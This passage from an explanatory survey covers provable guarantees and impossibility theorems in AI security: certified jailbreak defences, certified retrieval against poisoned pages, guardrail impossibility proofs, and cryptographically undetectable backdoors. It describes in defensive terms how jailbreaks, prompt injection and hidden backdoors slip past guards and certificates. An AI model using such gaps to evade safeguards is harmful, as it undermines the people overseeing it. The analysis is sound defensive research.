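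Exact verification is NP-hard, so it can take impractically long on a large network. Tools for large networks therefore usually compute looser ranges. The resulting proofs are valid, but the tools sometimes fail to prove a property that is true.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving the specified property in 1,982 and finding an input that violated it in the other 1,182. The table shows some of the networks and the inputs that the proofs had to cover.

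| Network | Parameters | Inputs to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five numbers describing the aircraft |
| Vision transformers that classify pictures | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of one brightness level in 255 |
| Indoor robot vision | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Camera movements such as 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values |

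VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition, and the 13-billion-parameter model in the poisoning experiments is nearly a hundred times as large. The competition's vision transformers are a closer comparison because language models are also transformers, but the ones that classify pictures had fewer than 80,000 parameters. The competition also included image generators with 500,000 to 68 million parameters, some of which used vision transformers. The proofs for these generators had to cover only small ranges of five input numbers.

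Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, but this makes it less accurate. One of the networks that Kaulen supplied for the competition labelled 84 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. For 66 percent of all the pictures, the label was correct and there was a proof that it would withstand changes of two brightness levels. A network trained to withstand changes of eight levels labelled 57 percent correctly and had proofs for 35 percent.

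Verifiers make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and the fourth-placed tool did so 94 times. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Even a correct proof may not apply exactly to the running network, because many verifiers assume perfect arithmetic, while computers round their results.

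### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed it over several decades, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recounts. It works with any model, and the simplest version takes little extra computing.

Suppose a clinic has a model that estimates the probability of each skin condition from a photograph, and the clinic wants sets of possible conditions that include the true one 90 percent of the time.

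1. The clinic collects 99 photographs with known diagnoses that the model did not train on. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each one, it calculates an error score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave the true condition.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest. Suppose this is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, it lists every condition with a score of 0.85 or less, and so a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives eczema 55 percent, psoriasis 30 percent and ringworm 10 percent, the set contains eczema and psoriasis.

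If the new patient resembles the calibration patients, the score of the true condition is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, the method uses the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of n calibration scores, where α is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the lists will then be long.

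The 90 percent is an average over patients. If one patient in ten is a rare case, the sets could be right for 95 percent of common cases and only 45 percent of rare ones and still reach 90 percent overall. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction* cites proofs that, in general, no such method can guarantee the rate for each individual input. A clinic can calibrate separately for a known group, such as patients with darker skin, if it has enough examples, but it has no examples of a condition that nobody has seen.

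An input designed by an attacker to fool the model also breaks the guarantee, because it does not resemble the calibration cases. NNV, one of the tools in the verification competition, offers a conformal method that can handle larger networks and inputs than its exact methods, but it gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

### Certificates for language models

Guarantees are harder to prove for text than for pictures because an attacker can write anything. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token messages. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier which can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try them all. A practical proof therefore needs a set of texts whose structure the verifier can exploit.

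Existing proofs cover small parts of the problem. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives certified bounds for attention, the mechanism that relates words to each other, in the first two layers of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. These bounds do not prove anything about the text the model writes.

One task in the verification competition concerned detecting when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a tiny network with about 4,000 parameters classifies them. The proof covers the tiny network's classification of every point in a box around known paraphrases of a sentence. Nobody has verified the language model that produces the numbers, so a new paraphrase could fall outside the box.

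Randomised smoothing is easier to adapt because it works with models of any size. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide random tokens of the user's message. Each copy shows the model only k of the message's N tokens, and the majority decides whether the model refuses. If an attacker changes R tokens, the share of copies that show none of them is

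P = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The model treats those copies exactly as before. In the worst case, all the other copies switch from refusing to complying, so the refusal is certain to survive only if

pA − pB > 2(1 − P)

If a message has 100 tokens, each copy shows 10 of them, and the model refuses 99 percent of the copies, the refusal is guaranteed to hold when up to six tokens are changed.

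Cheng and colleagues use a more lenient condition, pA − pB > 1 − 2P, which would certify 35. A message of three tokens shows that their condition is wrong. Suppose each copy shows one token, and two of the three tokens lead to a refusal. For one changed token, P is 2/3, so the lenient condition certifies that the refusal is safe. But an attacker can replace one of the two tokens that lead to a refusal with a token that leads the model to comply, and compliance then wins the vote by two to one. Their experimental result does not depend on the formula. On Llama-3, the defence reduced the success rate of a type of automated jailbreak from 84.2 to 1.2 percent.

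An earlier method, SmoothLLM, changes random characters instead of hiding tokens. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because success rates fell gradually as more characters changed. The paper instead allows for a small chance of success and bases its bounds on measurements of attacks. This makes the certificate more realistic, but it may not hold for new kinds of attack.

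Certificates for single messages also weaken over a conversation. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, calculate that if each turn is safe with a certified probability of 0.95, multiplying these bounds gives a bound of only 0.36 for 20 turns. The bound stays above 0.9 for only two turns.

They improve the bound by assuming that a conversation well within safe territory tends to stay there. If this happens with probability at least β on each turn, the whole conversation is safe with probability at least βᵏ after k turns. With β = 0.98, the bound is 0.67 after 20 turns. The theorem requires β to hold for every safe conversation and every permitted attack, but Liu and colleagues estimate it from samples. Even 100 samples without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence only that a rate is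 above about 0.97, which would give a bound of 0.55 after 20 turns.

The larger limitation is that these certificates cover only small edits. Liu and colleagues allow the attacker to edit about five characters of each message, and state that their guarantee does not extend to attacks that work through meaning. Someone who rewrites a forbidden request as a scene from a novel changes almost every token. Indirect prompt injection is even further from a small edit, because the attacker often writes the whole email or web page.

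### Certificates for systems that search

A chatbot that searches the web can compare several pages, so voting can protect it whatever a malicious page contains. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) describes RobustRAG, which divides the pages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone and then combines the answers. A malicious page can affect only its own group's answer. Combining the answers is difficult because correct answers can be worded differently, such as "Everest" and "Sagarmatha" for the highest mountain.

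*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) looks for contradictions between pages. The language model answers the question from each page separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. Software then finds the largest group of pages whose answers do not contradict each other, preferring pages that the search engine ranked higher, and gives only those pages to the language model. If three of five pages agree on the best-selling car and two promote different cars, it keeps the three.

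The guarantee requires that at most a fifth of the pages are malicious and that the contradiction checker rarely errs. The theorem's conditions allow more errors of one kind if there are fewer of another. For example, with 20 pages, four of them malicious, a checker that misses 30 percent of contradictions between honest and malicious answers must wrongly report a contradiction between two honest answers less than 0.8 percent of the time. The checker that Shen and colleagues used was right on 70.2 percent of a deliberately difficult test and about 91 percent of an ordinary one. These scores include other kinds of mistake, so they do not show whether the checker meets the conditions. The theorem also applies only when the number of pages is "large enough", and gives no specific probability for 20.

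Both methods need several independent honest sources, which an assistant summarising a single email doesn't have. The Pravda network's articles appeared mostly in answers on topics that few reliable sources covered, where malicious pages could be the majority.

### Inputs outside the stated set

Each of these guarantees covers inputs that someone described in advance, such as all pictures within a certain distance of a given picture or all patients who resemble earlier ones. The description can include cases nobody thought of individually. The collision-avoidance proofs, for example, cover every combination of five numbers within the stated ranges, so they would rule out a hidden flaw like KataGo's anywhere in those ranges. Such complete coverage is possible because five numbers are enough to describe the situation the network was built for.

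A second approaching aircraft or a frozen sensor can create a situation that the five numbers do not describe. Engineers could extend the description and prove the property again, but only after someone had thought of the problem. Guarantees from the code around a model avoid this difficulty because they hold for any text the model reads, but they limit only the agent's actions and cannot make its answers correct.

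## Protections that are proved impossible

An impossibility theorem in AI security is a proof that no program of a certain kind can meet a requirement in every case. Like certificates, these theorems depend on assumptions. A designer can often avoid the limit by using a different kind of program or weakening the requirement.

### Vassilev's theorem on guardrails

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (December 2025), Apostol Vassilev, lead author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, argues that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules, filters and classifiers that block requests a developer considers unacceptable. Vassilev extends a 1931 theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, which shows that any consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. He uses Gregory Chaitin's later version, which concerns the length of computer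 programs.

A very short program can print a million zeros. For most strings of a million random digits, however, the shortest program is about as long as the string itself. Vassilev applies Chaitin's reasoning to the prompts that a policy forbids:

1. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a number n. There are only finitely many programs of up to n bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts x, it is therefore true that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.
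3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some x. We could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a match, and outputs that x.
4. The search program contains the checker, some fixed instructions and the number n. Writing n takes only about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits for a million. If n is large enough, the whole search program is shorter than n bits.
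5. A program shorter than n bits would then output x, although the checker has verified that no such program exists. The checker therefore cannot verify the statement for any forbidden prompt.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. This does not follow, because the statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful. For example, a policy against every prompt containing the word "bomb" forbids infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies to it, but one line of code can block them all. The policy would be a poor one, since it blocks harmless questions about history and misses paraphrases, but the guardrail enforces it perfectly. A guardrail that blocks every prompt would let no attack through.

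Real models accept prompts only up to a maximum length. Vassilev offers a second version of the theorem for them, but it has a further gap. A program that contains a prompt and prints it is only slightly longer than the prompt. The statement in step 2 is therefore false for every prompt once n is slightly larger than the longest prompt. The search program contains the whole checker and still has to be shorter than n, so this version can work only if the checker is shorter than roughly the longest prompt.

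A prompt of a million tokens is about 32 million bits, at four characters per token and eight bits per character. A checker that includes a model with a billion 16-bit parameters is 16 billion bits, 500 times as much, so step 4 fails unless the checker can be compressed enormously. The argument may still work for a checker much smaller than the longest prompt. Vassilev treats the size of the search program's fixed part as out of scope.

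### NIST's conclusion

*IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026, and NIST announced its conclusion on 9 June. In its news release on the proof, NIST advises organisations to stop treating security as "one and done" and to monitor and update their systems continuously. It says red teams should keep searching for new adversarial prompts, and developers should keep updating guardrails to block them. Organisations should also prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make new attacks too expensive for attackers.

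The theorem also applies to updated guardrails, since each update produces another fixed set. NIST accepts this and describes the result as partial security.

Experiments support the advice better than the theorem does, since adaptive attacks repeatedly broke defences that had resisted weaker attacks. Vassilev also argues that filters fail in practice partly because language is ambiguous. A historian, a student or a thief could ask how people break bank encryption, and a filter that checks only the words may not be able to tell which of them is asking.

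### When an exact guard can exist

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) call a guard program exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, they prove that if a model can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always work out in finite time whether a given text breaks the policy.

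If a policy is undecidable, no program can correctly classify every text as permitted or forbidden, so no guard can enforce the policy exactly. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could make it exact by adding a list of exceptions. Every guard for an undecidable policy therefore makes infinitely many mistakes. If it lets no forbidden text through, it must block infinitely many permitted texts.

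A program can always check whether a text contains a phrase from a banned list, but no program can decide in every case whether a statement of arithmetic is false or whether another program would ever perform a harmful action. If outputs have a maximum length, every policy becomes decidable, because a guard could in principle store a list of all the forbidden texts. At realistic lengths, no computer could store that list, and a faster method may not exist. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) reports that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering prompts and filtering outputs can both be computationally infeasible.

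*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a defence that rewrites prompts before the model reads them must leave some prompt unchanged that does not count as safe. The proof assumes that similar prompts get similar rewrites, that safe prompts stay unchanged, and that prompts form a continuous range. Suppose each prompt has a harm score, and a score below 0.5 counts as safe. The defence leaves prompts with scores of 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Under these assumptions, it must also leave some prompt with a score of exactly 0.5 unchanged.

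Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs by computer, but the basic theorem guarantees only a borderline failure, in which a prompt falls exactly on the threshold between safe and unsafe. Real text changes in steps, so there may be no such prompt. To show that clearly unsafe prompts get through, they need further assumptions about how steeply the harm score rises. The theorem does not cover defences that block prompts outright, filter the model's output or change its training.

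### The finite-rulebook theorem

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, November 2026) considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must approve each one before it runs. The gatekeeper follows a rulebook that allows approval only on evidence a machine can check in a finite time. The paper's theorem states that no such rulebook can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one.

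The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can work out, for every possible computation, whether that computation will ever finish.

1. Take any computation, and write a program that runs it and deletes the company's files if it finishes.
2. This program is safe exactly when the computation never finishes.
3. A perfect rulebook would therefore contain evidence for every computation that never finishes.
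4. We could then run any computation while searching for that evidence. Either the computation would finish or the evidence would turn up, which would solve the halting problem.

For example, a program could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and delete the files if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which no one has proved or disproved.

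Pérez-Acle also shows how to write a safe program that a given rulebook fails to approve. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and deletes the files if it finds any. A reliable rulebook can never approve this program, so the search never ends and the files are safe.

Unlike Vassilev's proof, this one concerns the question that the gatekeeper has to answer. It also distinguishes between what evidence can and cannot confirm. Seeing a program delete files shows that it is unsafe, but no amount of watching can prove that a program will never delete them. A rule that every request must eventually get an answer is even harder to check, because an unanswered request may still get an answer, and answering one request doesn't prove that the program will answer the next.

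The theorem assumes that programs can run forever. With a time limit, the gatekeeper can run each program in a sealed environment for the full period and observe what it does. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than this in every case, because someone can write a program that runs the gatekeeper on its own code and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicted.

Confinement avoids the problem by intercepting the deletion when the program attempts it, so it requires no prediction. Alternatively, the gatekeeper can admit only programs it can prove safe, which means rejecting some safe ones. Linux does this with the verifier for eBPF, a feature that runs small programs inside the operating system's core.

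### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A bank might hire an outside company to train a model that approves loans. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest company could plant a backdoor that the bank cannot find. The company could then sell applicants a service that gets their loans approved by making tiny changes to their applications, such as to the last digits of the loan amount.

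One version works with any classifier but is hidden only from a tester who can query the model but not inspect it. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The company adds a check that makes the model approve a loan if the small details of the application contain a valid signature. The tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which this model differs from the original.

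Another version hides the backdoor even from someone who has the complete model and its training data. The company follows the agreed training method exactly, but chooses starting numbers that contain a hidden pattern when they should be random. Finding the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. The company, which knows the pattern, uses it to work out how to change an application.

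Goldwasser and colleagues proved this stronger result for a method called random Fourier features and for random networks with one hidden layer, both much simpler than a language model. The bank could block this attack by supplying the random numbers itself and requiring proof that the company used them. Producing the proof takes much more computing than the training alone, and this defense does not help if the bank also relies on the company to design the training.

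An outsider who only poisons training data does not control the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot get this kind of protection. If a model can learn to recognise the trigger from a certain number of examples, a defender can run the same training on the same number of examples and learn to recognise it too. But the defender needs examples already labelled by whether they activate the backdoor, which a developer who has never seen the backdoor in action does not have.

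### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a user could remove a backdoor without detecting it, and compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see. The user works out the answer to the suspicious input from the model's responses to random inputs, rather than relying on its response to the suspicious input itself.

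Suppose a program adds numbers on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2, but on a much larger clock. It gives wrong answers for 15 percent of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program calculate x + u and y − u, then add the results. The u cancels out, leaving x + y. Each attempt uses three calculations, so it goes wrong at most about 45 percent of the time. If the user repeats this many times with different values of u, the majority answer is almost certainly right.

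Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods work for models if the true answers closely follow a linear or polynomial formula, or certain simple rules such as small decision trees. A dishonest trainer cannot break this condition, because it concerns the true answers and not the model. However, nobody has such a formula for the correct reply to an email. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real systems.

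Randomised smoothing also queries a model many times, but only on inputs close to the original. An attacker who trains the model can corrupt its answers to all of those inputs without noticeably lowering its overall accuracy.

### Detecting altered inputs

If a classifier cannot label altered pictures correctly, a developer might settle for detecting and rejecting them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that this is not much easier. A detector is robust at distance ε if it labels the original picture correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within that distance. Tramèr turns any such detector into a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 and never rejects anything:

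1. An attacker moves a picture by at most ε/2. If the detector gives the altered picture a label, the classifier uses that label.
2. If the detector rejects the altered picture, the classifier searches for a picture within ε/2 of it that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original is that close and the detector accepts it.
3. The picture it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. The detector labels every picture it accepts within this distance correctly, so the classifier gives the right answer.

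The search in step 2 would take far too long, so a fast detector could exist even if no fast classifier is equally robust. The theorem is most useful for checking whether claims are plausible. For example, a detector that handles 90 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures at a distance of 8/255 implies a classifier that handles 90 percent at 4/255, but the best known classifier handled about 79 percent. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Later tests completely broke many of these detectors.

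### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

NIST's clause on knowledge limits depends on recognising unfamiliar inputs. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no algorithm can learn to do this reliably if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

Suppose a clinic trains a model on photographs of known skin conditions, and some cases of a new disease look exactly like eczema. The model must either flag photographs that look like this as unfamiliar or label them eczema. Flagging them causes needless alarms if the new disease is very rare, while labelling them eczema misses many cases if it is common. The model cannot learn which choice is better from the training photographs, because they include no cases of the new disease and so would be the same whether it is rare or common. A blood test that distinguishes the two diseases would help, but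 more photographs of eczema would not.

Detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, because the unfamiliar ones could be anywhere outside the training data. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection works, such as when unfamiliar pictures clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. For example, a model trained on pictures of skin could learn to reject a photograph of a car.

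*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) uses a weaker definition of success, in which the amount of training data needed may depend on what the unfamiliar inputs are like. Detection is then possible in some cases that the stricter definition rules out. But a developer who does not know what the unfamiliar inputs will be cannot tell when there is enough data.

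### Refusing too much

The standard reply to these theorems is that a system that refuses everything is safe but useless. For example, a gatekeeper that rejects every program never approves an unsafe one, and a detector that rejects every picture never mislabels one. Tramèr excludes such detectors by requiring correct labels for the original pictures, and Bhatt and colleagues exclude a defence that gives every prompt the same harmless rewrite. The theorems therefore limit the combination of safety, usefulness and generality.

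*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys impossibility theorems and concludes that those based on the limits of logical deduction rule out 100 percent guarantees of security. This conclusion holds for methods meant to work for every program and every policy, but a developer can still prove that a particular system obeys a particular rule.

Suppose a company wants an agent to write programs that add up its invoices. In a general programming language, no gatekeeper can approve every safe program and reject every unsafe one. The company could instead give the agent a small language whose commands only read an invoice, compare or add numbers, and print a total, and whose only loop goes through the file once. Every program in this language finishes, and none can delete a file or send a message, so the gatekeeper can approve any program that uses only these commands. The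 agent can't write any other kind of program, though, and it may still add up the wrong column.

Simple rules reject a larger share of safe programs when the programs are more varied. Pérez-Acle tested a rule that rejects any program containing the forbidden action, even if the program never reaches it. Among very small model programs, the rule approved 71.9 percent of the safe ones with three possible states and 47.3 percent of those with five.

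Refusals can also cause harm. Amer and colleagues point out that a blocked answer may contain a warning or a remedy that someone needs. A medical assistant that refuses all questions about overdoses cannot tell a parent what to do when a child has swallowed pills.

### Why "not always" does not mean "not often"

A guard can misjudge infinitely many possible replies and still rarely make a mistake in use. Suppose 99.9 percent of the replies from a help desk's model come from a list of 10,000, and staff have judged each one. The guard passes the acceptable replies on the list and blocks everything else. It would wrongly block infinitely many replies the model could write, but at most 0.1 percent of those it does write, and no forbidden reply would get through. Amer and colleagues proved that such a list exists for any policy and any error rate above zero, provided the pattern of use stays the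 same, but someone still has to judge the replies on it.

To measure how often ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million at random and found that 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test that ran each one for eight steps missed 30.2 percent of the unsafe ones. The test missed 2.9 percent with 16 steps and 0.2 percent with 32. With 128 steps, it missed none, whatever the program's length. But when Pérez-Acle wrote programs to defeat particular gatekeepers, every gatekeeper that did not run them for the full time limit was wrong about all of them.

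A low average error rate therefore says little about losses from attacks. If an attacker makes a share α of all requests, succeeds with probability σ and causes damage of at least λ each time, the expected loss per request is at least

α · σ · λ

If one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time and causes $10,000 of damage each time, the expected loss is at least $0.50 per request, or $500,000 over a million requests. This holds no matter how rarely the guard makes mistakes on ordinary requests.
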